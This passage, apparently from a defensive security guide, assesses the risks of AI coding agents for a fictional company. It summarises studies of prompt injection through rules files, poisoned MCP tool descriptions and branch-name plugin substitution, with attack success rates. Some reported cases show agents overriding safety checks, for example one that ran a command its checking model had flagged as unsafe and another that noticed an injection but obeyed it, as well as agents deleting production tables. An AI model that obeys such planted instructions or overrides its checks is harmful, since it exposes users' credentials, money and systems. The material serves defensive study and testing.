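| GitHub Copilot | No CVE | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2025-64660 |
| JetBrains Junie | CVE-2025-58335 | – | – |
| Zed | – | CVE-2025-55012 | – |
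| Kiro | No CVE | – | – |
| Claude Code | Security warning | Security warning | – |

The same attack led to a CVE for one product, a warning to users for another and no CVE for a third. Counting CVEs is therefore a poor way to choose between products. Cursor has three in the table and Claude Code has none, but two of the attacks applied to both. A supplier that publishes many records may be more willing to treat such behaviour as a defect in its own product.

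The two attacks that run code also work only if the agent can write files without approval, which the products allowed by default for files inside the open project. Penhallow can reduce its exposure by changing that default, and could increase it by loosening a setting on a fully patched product. A scan of version numbers would miss both changes.

Marzouk advises developers to use these tools only with projects and files they trust. That is difficult for Penhallow, whose agent has to read customer complaints.

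### Plugin4Shell

Penhallow's refund skill includes a script that someone could swap after the team approves it (row 7). The usual protection is pinning, in which the team reviews one version of the code and records its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies that version. The agent should then install only that version.

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked which code they had received (*Plugin4Shell*). Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute malicious code, which would run with the developer's access.

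*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the substitution worked. Git, which stores the code's history, lets a branch (a separate line of changes) have almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash. If a branch has the same name as the pinned hash, Git uses the branch. The agent installed the attacker's branch and reported a clean installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a different error with the same result. The fix is a single check after the download that stops the installation if the code doesn't match the pin.

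| Product | Status on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product |

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does nothing after installing a plugin. The attacker still needs control of the plugin's repository, but in earlier research AIR counted 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that outsiders had hijacked by taking over their repositories. AIR may gain from publicising the flaw, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it says in its announcement that customers using both were unaffected. Constantin's account of the fixes still gives good reason to take the flaw seriously.

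Because the flaw is in the agent, a plugin marketplace can't fully fix it. A marketplace could accept only code hosts that refuse branch names that look like hashes, but AIR points out that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI users. Those users have no update to install, so Penhallow's patching process would have to end with removing Gemini CLI.

Plugin4Shell also affects what Penhallow can prove, because the agent's installation record would show the approved version even though different code had run. Penhallow could keep its own fingerprint of the approved files and use a program the agent can't change to compare it with the installed files before each session.

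### Where CWE labels lose the cause

A CVE record usually carries a CWE label for the type of weakness. CVE-2025-53773, a vulnerability in Copilot, is labelled CWE-77, command injection. In a conventional command injection, a program passes special characters from a user into a command, and the programmer can fix this by removing or neutralising them. But ordinary language could cause Copilot to edit its own settings, so an engineer who knew only the label might look for the wrong fix.

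Two studies from autumn 2026 tried to apply CWE to large collections of AI security problems. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined 342 reports about OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE also investigated. Of these, 162 came from Reddit posts and 180 from GitHub issues. Two people reviewed each report, and a third settled their disagreements. One report can describe several weaknesses, so the team assigned 521 CWE labels in total, of 59 types.

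Access problems, such as missing authentication or overly broad permissions, account for 35.3% of the labels, exposure of sensitive data for 18.4%, and injection for 16.7%. These are shares of what people chose to report, and the researchers did not confirm that each weakness was exploitable. OpenClaw is a personal assistant, so a coding agent in a locked-down container might produce a different mix.

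Akhond and colleagues could fit the reports into CWE but needed a second taxonomy to explain them. The most common label in the injection group is CWE-20, improper input validation, which covers any program that fails to check its input. They therefore added categories from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public project that classifies failures of AI systems. The closest AVID categories for the injection group include bypassing the model's safeguards and poisoning the content it takes in. These describe the attack better, but Akhond and colleagues used AVID only to interpret the results, not to label each report.

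They also describe six ways in which ordinary weaknesses become worse in an agent:

- The agent treats outside content as instructions.
- It picks a tool with more privileges than the request needs.
- Secrets stay in its context or memory and come out later.
- Skills and plugins gain the trust that the user gave to the agent.
- It repeats a costly action while nobody is watching.
- Missing logs or approvals leave people unable to tell what it did.

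Several of these weaknesses can occur together at Penhallow. The agent treats a hostile ticket as an instruction and uses a powerful tool to follow it, and the session log doesn't record why. Three CWE labels would identify the three weaknesses but not show that one led to the next.

In *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some CWE entries are too coarse. They studied applications built on models that return a quick decision, such as a choice or a probability, instead of text. Some of these applications use the decision to allow or block a command, much as Claude Code's auto mode does. The study covers 1,359 vulnerabilities in 523 applications, from September to November 2026.

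Their clearest example is CWE-863, incorrect authorisation. It covers a list of pre-approved commands so broad that risky commands skip the model's check. It also covers a program that accepts the model's verdict in place of a required human approval. Penhallow would repair the first by shortening the list and the second by restoring the human approval. Only the second would break a promise to an auditor that a person approves every change (row 18).

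CWE can also be too fine-grained. It assigns different numbers to failing to check the type of a model's answer and failing to check that its probabilities add up to one, although in both cases the program accepts a malformed answer. Li and colleagues therefore created 17 types of their own and kept the CWE numbers as notes.

In one group of 77 failures, the application carried on unsafely when the model's decision failed or was unavailable. One program used a model to decide whether to allow a command. When the provider rejected the request, the program displayed a warning and allowed the command anyway. Penhallow should test for this by disconnecting the automatic check on its agent's commands (row 16) and seeing whether the next command still runs.

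Li and colleagues searched the CVE database for these applications and found no relevant records, though the applications were only weeks old. Most of the vulnerabilities had a low impact, but 276 had a high impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Developers had started to repair 80.1% of the 1,359 vulnerabilities, so many were known and being fixed without appearing in a company's scanner.

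Missing logs rarely appear in either study. Li and colleagues classify five of their 1,359 vulnerabilities as insufficient audit logging, and Akhond and colleagues put 18 of their 521 labels in a wider monitoring group. CWE has an entry for the problem, CWE-778, so the low numbers probably reflect what people report. A user who notices an exposed key may not notice a missing log until an investigator asks for it.

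### The dropped tables

Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 suggestions from users for making OpenClaw safer. The most common, at 27%, was to restrict access, for example by giving the agent a token that can only create pull requests. A company has to make that change itself, because it depends on which credentials the company has given the agent.

Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe a team where three developers had turned off approval for individual commands because the requests interrupted their work. The same development environments held credentials that could reach production databases. They argue that security teams should track such exposures as vulnerabilities even when every product works as documented.

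During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The developers had recently created these tables as temporary ones and planned to rebuild them. A review found that the deletions were authorised, and the company lost no data. But the controls did not distinguish temporary tables from important ones, so a different task could have led to data loss. The agents, databases and credentials had all worked correctly, so there was no product defect to give a vulnerability identifier and no patch to install.

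### Working out effective authority

The company could have found the problem earlier by working out the agents' effective authority, meaning everything they could cause in practice. This covers more than any single permission in an access system, but excludes any advertised tool effect that is reliably blocked.

Penhallow can work it out one effect at a time. For live refunds (row 12), the team checks each step of the suspected route, from the shell through the forgotten cloud key (row 10) to the refund service.

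The team then looks for anything that would stop the agent from issuing live refunds. A network rule that blocks the refund service reduces the agent's effective authority, even if the key stays in the container. The team should still remove the key, since someone could copy it and use it elsewhere. A sentence in AGENTS.md forbidding live refunds doesn't reduce the agent's effective authority, because the agent can ignore it.

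Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that the full extent of this authority can be hard to establish. An agent may discover another credential, start a second agent or change its environment while it works. The calculation is most reliable for a specific effect that the team can test.

### When an exposure deserves its own record

Salomon and colleagues call such an exposure an "agentic posture vulnerability". A posture is the lasting combination of tools, credentials, settings and controls around an agent. It qualifies if it meets all four conditions:

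1. It lasts beyond a single event or session.
2. It applies to a type of task that the company approves or routinely expects.
3. It lets the agent cause a consequential effect.
4. That effect exceeds the agent's mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for the company to trace and govern it.

The mandate is what the agent is authorised to do for the task, which may be less than its tools allow. A team establishes it from the developer's request, the ticket, company policy and any approved exceptions. This evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave it unclear whether the action is authorised. If it is unclear, a person has to review the action.

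Penhallow's cloud key meets all four conditions. It has been in the container since last spring, debugging refunds is routine, the key can move money, and a request to fix a bug does not authorise a payment. A missing log can also qualify, but only if the agent has consequential authority and the gap prevents the company from governing the agent. Penhallow would record a gap that hides who sent a refund, but could treat missing test output as an ordinary logging fault.

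The proposal includes six recurring patterns, which can overlap.

| Pattern | How it could look at Penhallow |
|---|---|
| Unsafe agency configuration | Commands run without approval while the live refund service is within reach |
| Unreviewed installed capability | A developer adds an MCP server without telling the security team |
| Over-broad connector authority | The issue-tracker token can read and edit every customer's tickets |
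| Unmediated credential access | The agent can read the forgotten cloud key |
| Unobserved execution reach | The agent changes a service that doesn't record who made the change |
| Collapsed environment boundaries | A debugging session can reach live payment systems |

Salomon and colleagues want a record for each exposure that lists its scope, the task it applies to, the reachable effects, the evidence, an owner and the change that will remove it. For the dropped tables, the remedy was to make production access read-only by default, grant more access only when needed and require separate authorisation for any change to a production database's structure. The team would then repeat the test on every affected agent before closing the record. An alert for the command that deletes a table would not be enough, because the agent could damage the database in another way.

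### Is this only excessive privilege?

An experienced security engineer could reply that this is just excessive privilege under a new name. Companies have long found administrators with too much access, test systems connected to production and passwords stored in the wrong place. OWASP already lists excessive agency as a risk, and teams can record dangerous configurations without a new type of vulnerability.

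Salomon and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the proposal is not a new class of root cause and builds on excessive agency, misconfiguration and excessive access. They also call their title "deliberately rhetorical", since agents have ordinary defects that should still get CVEs. They argue that one lasting record works better than a series of alerts, because the same access can lead to a deleted table in one session and a leaked credential in the next.

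That claim is plausible but untested. They propose comparing their method with ordinary alert handling to see whether teams using it assign more owners, close more exposures and close them sooner. All three work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents. They offer only one anonymised case, which can't show how common the problem is, and nobody else can check it because they have not released its records.

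The definition also leaves the team to judge which checks were required. The deletions matched the developers' intentions, so the case depends mainly on the missing approval. But the fourth condition refers to a "required" check, and the developers could turn their checks off. A company with no written rule about production databases would have to decide afterwards what it should have required. Penhallow can avoid this by writing down now which effects always need approval, starting with live refunds.

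Penhallow can enter the cloud key in its existing vulnerability tracker, with an owner, a deadline and a test for closing it, and doesn't need the new name to do so. The new name would be worth adopting only if people using the old categories kept sending the problem to the wrong team or closing it too early.

### What a clean scan shows

If Penhallow's next scan comes back clean, the team can tell its auditor that the scanner found no installed version matching a vulnerability record in its database on that date. This is useful evidence that the company keeps up with published flaws. The team should attach a list of the products and versions the scanner recognised, because a clean result doesn't cover any editor or plugin the scanner didn't check.

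The team also needs to read suppliers' release notes and security warnings, which may report a fix before a CVE appears, or a problem that never gets a CVE. If a supplier decides not to fix a flaw, someone at Penhallow has to decide whether to remove the product.

Version numbers don't show anything about the cloud key or whether the agent can send refunds. To check those, the team can use a test account and the agent's permissions to try, from inside the agent's container, to send a refund, edit the agent's settings and erase the session log. Each attempt should fail or stop for approval. The team can keep the dated results with the scan and repeat the attempts whenever someone changes the agent's tools, credentials or network access.

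## Experiments that attack or test coding agents

Penhallow knows from the catalogues that a hostile ticket could take over its agent, but the catalogue entries seldom include a success rate. Some researchers have measured this rate by attacking agents under controlled conditions, and others have measured what agents get wrong when nobody attacks them.

### AIShellJack

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe AIShellJack, a program they built to attack coding agents automatically and record the commands the agents run. They started from Atomic Red Team, a free library of commands that security teams use to check whether their monitoring detects attacks. Each command corresponds to a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK. They described the commands in neutral language and put each description in a file of coding rules, which plays the same role as Penhallow's AGENTS.md. They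 produced 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques.

In each test, AIShellJack opened an open-source project containing a poisoned rules file and prompted the agent to restructure the code. The tests covered two products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in nine combinations of product, model and project. There were 2,826 tests, each run once.

When Cursor chose the model automatically, 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one of those projects, attacks on Copilot succeeded 52.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success if the agent ran a command that matched it, even if the command did not finish. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action.

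The team had turned off command approval in both products. A Penhallow developer in manual mode would see an approval request, although Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous requests. Blocking the terminal doesn't fully prevent the attack. In another 314 tests, the attack text instructed the agent to put the command inside a program file, and 277 of the files (88.2%) contained the malicious code. At Penhallow, that code could run when a developer tried out the program or when the automatic build tested it (row 17).

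The wording of an attack affected its success much more than the developer's request did. The researchers tried 20 of the attacks with five different requests, and 15 to 19 succeeded each time. When they kept the request the same and changed how the rules file presented the attack, 0 to 19 succeeded.

In one attack, Cursor received a request for cloud credentials that did not give their location. It searched the whole disk, then switched to the users' home folders for efficiency. An attacker would therefore not need to know where Penhallow's forgotten cloud key is (row 10).

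### How the numbers change when others repeat them

The range of 41% to 84% comes from results for models from 2025, but newer publications repeat it, which can make it look more recent. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range for the same product versions and models. It adds examples of other attack routes, such as file names and chat messages, but no new measurements.

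Maloyan and Namiot also repeat the range in their January 2026 review of 78 studies, but they attach the 84% to data theft and the 41% to persistence (attacks that secure lasting access). In the original, 84.1% is Cursor's result on one project across all kinds of attack, and 41.1% is Copilot's result with Gemini. Averaged over Cursor's five projects, data theft succeeded in 55.6% of tests, the lowest rate of any category, and persistence in 62.7%, so the review reverses the order of the two.

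Other numbers in the review are inconsistent. The abstract gives 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while the list of contributions gives 31 and 12. The abstract also reports that attacks succeed more than 85% of the time when the attacker adapts to the defence, but the success rates in the review's table of six defences range from 78% to 93%. Maloyan and Namiot took these rates from other papers and did not repeat the experiments. Their review is a good way to find studies, but Penhallow should take any figure for its threat model from the original study.

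### Poisoned tools in current products

Later studies moved from rules files to MCP servers. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compared seven products: Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow. They planted controlled attacks in tools and intercepted the resulting calls. Claude Desktop had strong protections, while Cursor did poorly, as it also did in the MCP threat-modelling study.

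They also gave each product a risk rating based on its design and published reports. They rated Claude Code "low to medium", Cursor "medium to high" and Cline "high". Penhallow can't turn these ratings into probabilities, but the criteria are a useful checklist for choosing a product. The criteria include whether a person has to approve tool calls and whether the tools run in a sandbox. The researchers separately checked whether each product keeps an audit log.

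*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measures how often attacks on coding agents succeed, and a later revision adds releases from 2026. In the main attack, the attacker controls an MCP server and uses a tool's description to get the agent to call that tool. The tool's output then gets the agent to download and run a program, although the user asked only for a maze game. The researchers ran up to ten attempts on each combination of product and model.

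The table shows some of their results. The first two columns of results use the same model, so the difference between them comes from changes to the harness or from chance. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Product | Older release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Newer release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Newer release, Claude Opus 4.7 | Newer release, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70% | 0% | 0% | – |
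| Cursor | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Cline | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Trae | – | – | – | 100% |

Claude Code and Cursor became much more resistant to the attack without a change of model. Xie and colleagues attribute this to both products no longer putting full tool descriptions into the prompt, a separation they call the decisive layer of defence. But Claude Opus 4.7 also resisted the attack in Cline and Windsurf, which had not made this change, so a more resistant model was enough by itself against this attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, followed the attacker's instructions every time in three products, so newer models are not always more resistant.

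Ten attempts are too few to show that a product is safe. An attack that works 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about one time in 20. The 0% for Claude Code is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a success rate that would worry Penhallow.

The researchers also tried attack texts adapted from three public benchmarks. These almost always failed on products that the researchers' own attack took over every time. If a supplier quotes a near-zero attack success rate on a public benchmark, Penhallow should ask whether anyone has attacked the product with text written for that product.

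In an older version of Claude Code, a second model checked each command before it ran. It flagged the attacker's command as unsafe, but the main model treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command. Penhallow should therefore test that a refusal from its automatic check (row 16) stops the command.

### Poisoned descriptions across 12 frameworks

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026) separates the effect of the model from that of the surrounding software on a larger scale. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 12 frameworks in combination with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. The frameworks are mostly libraries, such as LangChain, that developers use to build their own agents, and most of the scenarios hide instructions in a tool's description. Each agent had access to a planted secret, ordinary tools and a malicious server.

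This gave 9,720 combinations, which they ran in July 2026. They excluded errors and unsupported combinations, which left 9,215 results. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of them, or 22.9%.

The secret demonstrably reached the attacker in 255 cases, or 2.8% of the results. In another 487, the agent contacted the attacker's address without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a tool call that served the attack, but nothing arrived at the address, mostly because many of those calls went to the experiment's dummy tools, which never sent anything. The rate of theft from a similar system could therefore be well above 2.8%.

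The model made most of the difference. The table shows seven of the 18.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's three newer models all had rates below 2%, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for the two older ones. Mistral's newer large model did worse than the one before it. The attacks came from published work, so a model may resist them partly because it saw similar ones in training.

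Claude Sonnet 5 was also among the models below 2%, with ten successful attacks against it. In four of those, it wrote that it had spotted a prompt injection but still made the call the attacker wanted. A warning in the session log therefore doesn't prove that the agent stopped.

Nine of the 12 frameworks had rates between 23% and 26%, and none had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. One project replied that the software hosting the agent should review tool calls, and another that its library only passes on what the MCP server provides. If Penhallow builds an agent with one of these libraries, it will have to inspect tool descriptions itself. A simple scanner that the researchers wrote caught only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

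### What a 1% success rate means over 200 attempts

A success rate of 1% can sound negligible, but an attacker can try more than once. Suppose that each hostile text has a probability p of taking over the agent, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the odds of the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

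1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% and n is 200, this is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The table shows the same calculation for Claude Fable 5's rate and for the average in the framework study.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 22.9% | 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Here n is the number of hostile texts the agent reads, not the number of tickets. If Penhallow handles 10,000 tickets a year and three contain an attack, n is three.

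Real attempts are not independent, partly because the same text tends to get the same result each time. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations of text, model and framework had the same outcome. If each attack had independently had a 22.9% chance of success, the two runs would have agreed only about 65% of the time (0.229² + 0.771²). Whether an attack works therefore depends much more on the combination than on chance.

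An average success rate of 1% could even mean that one text in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. In that case, sending one randomly chosen text 200 times would still give only a 1% chance of success, but someone who already knew which text worked would need to send it only once.

Attackers can also install the same product, try different texts on their own copy and send Penhallow only the one that works. Xie and colleagues did something similar when they extracted each product's standing instructions and tailored their attack to them. For each of the six defences in Maloyan and Namiot's table, the attack success rate first reported was below 12%, but it rose to between 78% and 93% once the attacker could keep adjusting the attack.

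Failures can also happen together. If someone poisons Penhallow's AGENTS.md, every developer's agent reads the same text on the same day. But a developer who notices one failed attack can warn colleagues and remove the text before it reaches anyone else.

The formula is therefore good for showing a manager why 1% isn't negligible, but not for forecasting how many attacks will succeed next year. Penhallow can do more to limit the damage from a successful attack than to make one less likely. Once the team revokes the cloud key, a hijacked agent can't use it to send refunds, however many attempts the attacker makes.

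### Agents that copy existing vulnerabilities

An agent can also make software less secure without an attacker. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested whether agents copy flaws from the code around them (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026). They gave an agent the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure.

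The researchers' more realistic test used 20 tasks from five open-source C and C++ projects. For each task, they removed a piece of code where a known memory flaw had once been and asked the agent to fill the gap. Five models attempted every task five times in each version of the project. An attempt counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw did not trigger it.

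All five models, including the newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure results fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest fall, from 91% to 42%.

The effect was smaller when the agent didn't need the existing code for its task. In a second test, three models wrote 96 web applications from scratch in folders next to finished, unrelated ones. The average gap between applications written next to secure neighbours and those written next to insecure ones was 7.8 points. Agents also wrote more secure applications next to secure neighbours than in an empty project.

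Many companies tell their agents to follow existing conventions. In the C and C++ tasks, an instruction to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points, and a similar line in Penhallow's AGENTS.md could have the same effect. Telling the agent to be careful with existing code, or to follow security best practice, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points.

When the researchers asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Without such a request, the agents rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in the final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable results, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

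Penhallow could therefore add a review request after each change, before a person approves the pull request (row 18). Sun and colleagues asked for reviews only of code they already knew was vulnerable, so their figures don't show how many false alarms this step would produce. Penhallow should also repair known flaws in the refund service before it asks an agent to extend that code.

These figures don't measure how often agents add flaws in ordinary work, because the researchers chose places where a flaw had already occurred and similar code existed nearby. They then edited the similar code to create the two versions. The comparison shows that the surrounding code causes part of the problem. How often this happens at Penhallow depends on how many old flaws its code contains.

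### Code for a company with a SOC 2 audit

Code with no exploitable flaw can also fail an audit. Under the SOC 2 framework, outside auditors examine a service company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), from the compliance company Vanta, tests whether Claude models include such controls in the code they write.

The test used Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on four tasks. Each model did every task twice, once with no mention of security and once with a sentence saying that the data was sensitive and the code subject to SOC 2. The testers scored each of the 24 resulting programs against a list of 12 to 15 items, such as encryption and access logs, which they had written before seeing any code. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

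| Task | Items met with no mention of security | Items met with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| Database set-up | 77–88% | 100% |
| File upload with personal data | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Tool for cloud storage | 47–50% | 87–100% |

The abstract's range of 23 to 50 points for the gain from the added sentence leaves out the login service, where the three models gained 0, 7 and 3 points. Even with the general instruction, the programs lacked some controls, such as multi-factor authentication and a way to close accounts, so a team that wants these has to name them. Penhallow could list them in AGENTS.md, but it would still have to check the result.

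The testers started with a list of four dangerous constructions and found none of them in the first 16 programs. They then extended the list, searched the same files again, and found a debugging page that could let an outsider run commands and two programs that let people download files without logging in. As in the coverage studies, the result depended heavily on what was on the list.

A simple automatic scorer that searched the code for set patterns was also unreliable. It disagreed with a more careful review, by an AI model, on 27 of 216 judgements. In 21 of these it was too strict. But when the testers scored Opus 5's programs, it also passed a setting that skipped the final backup when someone deleted a non-production database. Penhallow shouldn't offer an auditor this kind of scan as its only evidence.

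Each score comes from a single attempt, so small differences between models mean little. SOC 2 has no official checklist for code, so the testers wrote their own, and the scores are not audit results. Some missing items might not matter in practice, because Amazon's cloud storage now encrypts new files and blocks public access by default. Crediting these two protections would raise the lowest score from 47% to 60%.

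The models also worked in empty folders. In a mature project, they might copy either good controls or security gaps from the existing code. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested copied good controls when the surrounding code was secure.

### What Penhallow has to test for itself

None of these experiments used Penhallow's combination of settings, credentials and network rules. AIShellJack ran with approvals off, while a Penhallow developer may use auto mode, which could stop some of those commands. The framework study gave every agent a way to send data out, which Penhallow's network rules might block. On the other hand, no experiment gave its agents Penhallow's forgotten cloud key, so the published success rates don't measure how much money a hijacked agent could send.

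The studies also tested different model versions. The poisoned-tool experiments used no model newer than July 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra appear only in the study of copied flaws, and their results there don't show how well they resist a hostile ticket.

Penhallow can measure this on a copy of its own system with fake customers and worthless credentials. The team would put a harmless instruction in a test ticket, such as one to create an empty file with an unusual name, and ask the agent to fix an ordinary bug. For each run, the team should record whether the agent followed the instruction, which control stopped it if it didn't, and whether the session log links the action to the ticket.

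If the agent resists in all 300 independent runs, the team can be about 95% confident that attacks of the kind tested succeed less than 1% of the time. Running one attack text 300 times would not support this conclusion, because the same text tends to get the same result. The team would learn more from many different texts, including some that a tester has adapted after earlier ones failed.

The team should record the date of the results and the versions of the model and the harness. With the same model, the attack by Xie and colleagues worked 70% of the time on one release of Claude Code and never on a later one. Another update could just as easily make an agent more vulnerable.

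## Records of incidents in real use

Penhallow's managers accept that attacks on agents work in experiments, but they also want to know what has gone wrong elsewhere. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the answer. It describes a new public collection of 487 records of events that involved AI agents and became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a permanent number, so people can cite an event as they would a CVE.

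### How an event gets into the registry

The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, suppliers' statements, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487. Each incident gets one record, whether it is a campaign with many victims or a single deleted folder, so the number of records doesn't show how many people the incidents affected.

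Every record needs an exact quotation from at least one source that the researchers retrieved. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source. The quotation proves that somebody made the claim, but the researchers did not independently check each claim.

One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person reviewed all 487 records with those labels in view, so the study can't show how often two people working separately would have agreed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it.

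### Separating harm from demonstrations

The registry has one label for how an event became public and another for whether it did harm. Harm counts as real only if a real party suffered the consequences. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that OWASP cites as its example of goal hijack, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

The last two columns of the table cover only events in which a generative AI system itself took the action. They leave out, for example, failures of physical systems such as driverless vehicles.

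| How the event became public | All records | With real harm | Generative agent acted | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or an attempt | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Something failed with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Someone reported a flaw to the supplier | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

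Of the 81 harmful events in the last column, 34 had no attacker. This supports Penhallow's decision to give accidents their own column in the inventory. A team that tests its agent only with hostile text would miss such accidents. Kumar and colleagues found this gap in InjecAgent, a public benchmark, because all 1,054 of its cases contain an attacker's instruction.

Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved real harm, but that share depends heavily on who publishes and is not a reliable estimate of how often agent incidents cause harm. The website Embrace The Red, which published the Copilot settings flaw, is the main source for 75 of the records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without them the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

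The figures on autonomy are just as easy to misuse. Real harm appears in 54% of the records where the agent was fully autonomous and 8% of those where a person had to approve the action. This gap doesn't prove to Penhallow's managers that approval works, because 23 of the 25 records with approval came from reported flaws or demonstrations, which seldom involve harm regardless of approval. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of sources, they got 45% for full autonomy and 41% with approval. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence about approval prompts, because it measured how many dangerous commands people caught.

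### Why every record fits an OWASP category

Kumar and colleagues matched the records to OWASP's ten risks for agents. They excluded 36 of the 487 records as outside the list's scope, mostly failures of non-generative systems to perceive their surroundings or plan a movement. They gave each of the remaining 451 at least one code.

Of the 451 records, 350 have more than one code and 101 have exactly one. There are 964 code assignments in total, an average of 2.14 per record, so adding up the records under each code would count many events two or three times.

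The researchers use the codes as an index for finding similar cases and warn against using them to rank risks. For 175 of the records, the codes come entirely from rules the team wrote, with no earlier judgement by a curator. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, nevertheless suggests that a query could settle whether goal hijack accounts for most real attacks on agents. A query would count the labels, but it could not correct for what people chose to publish or for the overlap between codes.

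Every record within scope fitted a category in the OWASP list. This was likely from the start, because the categories are so broad that almost any harmful action by an agent fits either "tool misuse" or "rogue agents". Under the registry's rules, "tool misuse" applies when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges, and "rogue agents" applies when it behaves harmfully outside its authorised scope.

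Classifying incidents after they happen is also much easier than predicting them. If Penhallow's agent sent a live refund tomorrow, an analyst could file it under "tool misuse" within a minute. To predict that refund from the category alone, someone would have to know that the container holds a cloud key and that the key gives access to the refund service.

A fairer test would give a team a dated edition of a catalogue and a description of a system as it was before an incident. Without knowing what happened next, the team would write down what could go wrong, and the researchers would check whether the incident was among the team's answers. Kumar and colleagues did not attempt this. They also could not have tested foresight with events from before December 2025, when OWASP released its list, because OWASP already knew about some of them. The announcement cites two of the three incidents below.

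### The tampered Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS that is available as an extension for the VS Code editor. In July 2025 someone added malicious code to the extension, and AWS distributed that code to users in an official release.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to an access token with excessive permissions in the system that built the extension. The attacker used the token to put code into the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. AWS replaced the token, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0.

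According to the CVE description on Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* page, the injected code ran when the extension started and was designed to call the command-line version of Amazon Q. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes the commands as an attempt to delete users' files and cloud resources. In effect, the attacker planned to use each victim's own assistant to do the damage. A syntax error stopped the code from working, and AWS found no changes to any customer's systems.

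To foresee this attack, a customer would have had to list three things:

- the extension and its version, with a note on whether it updates itself
- the other agents on the machine that the extension can start
- the files and cloud credentials within reach of those agents

Penhallow's row 21 already covers the possibility that someone slips code into an update. How much such an update could delete would depend on the forgotten cloud key (row 10).

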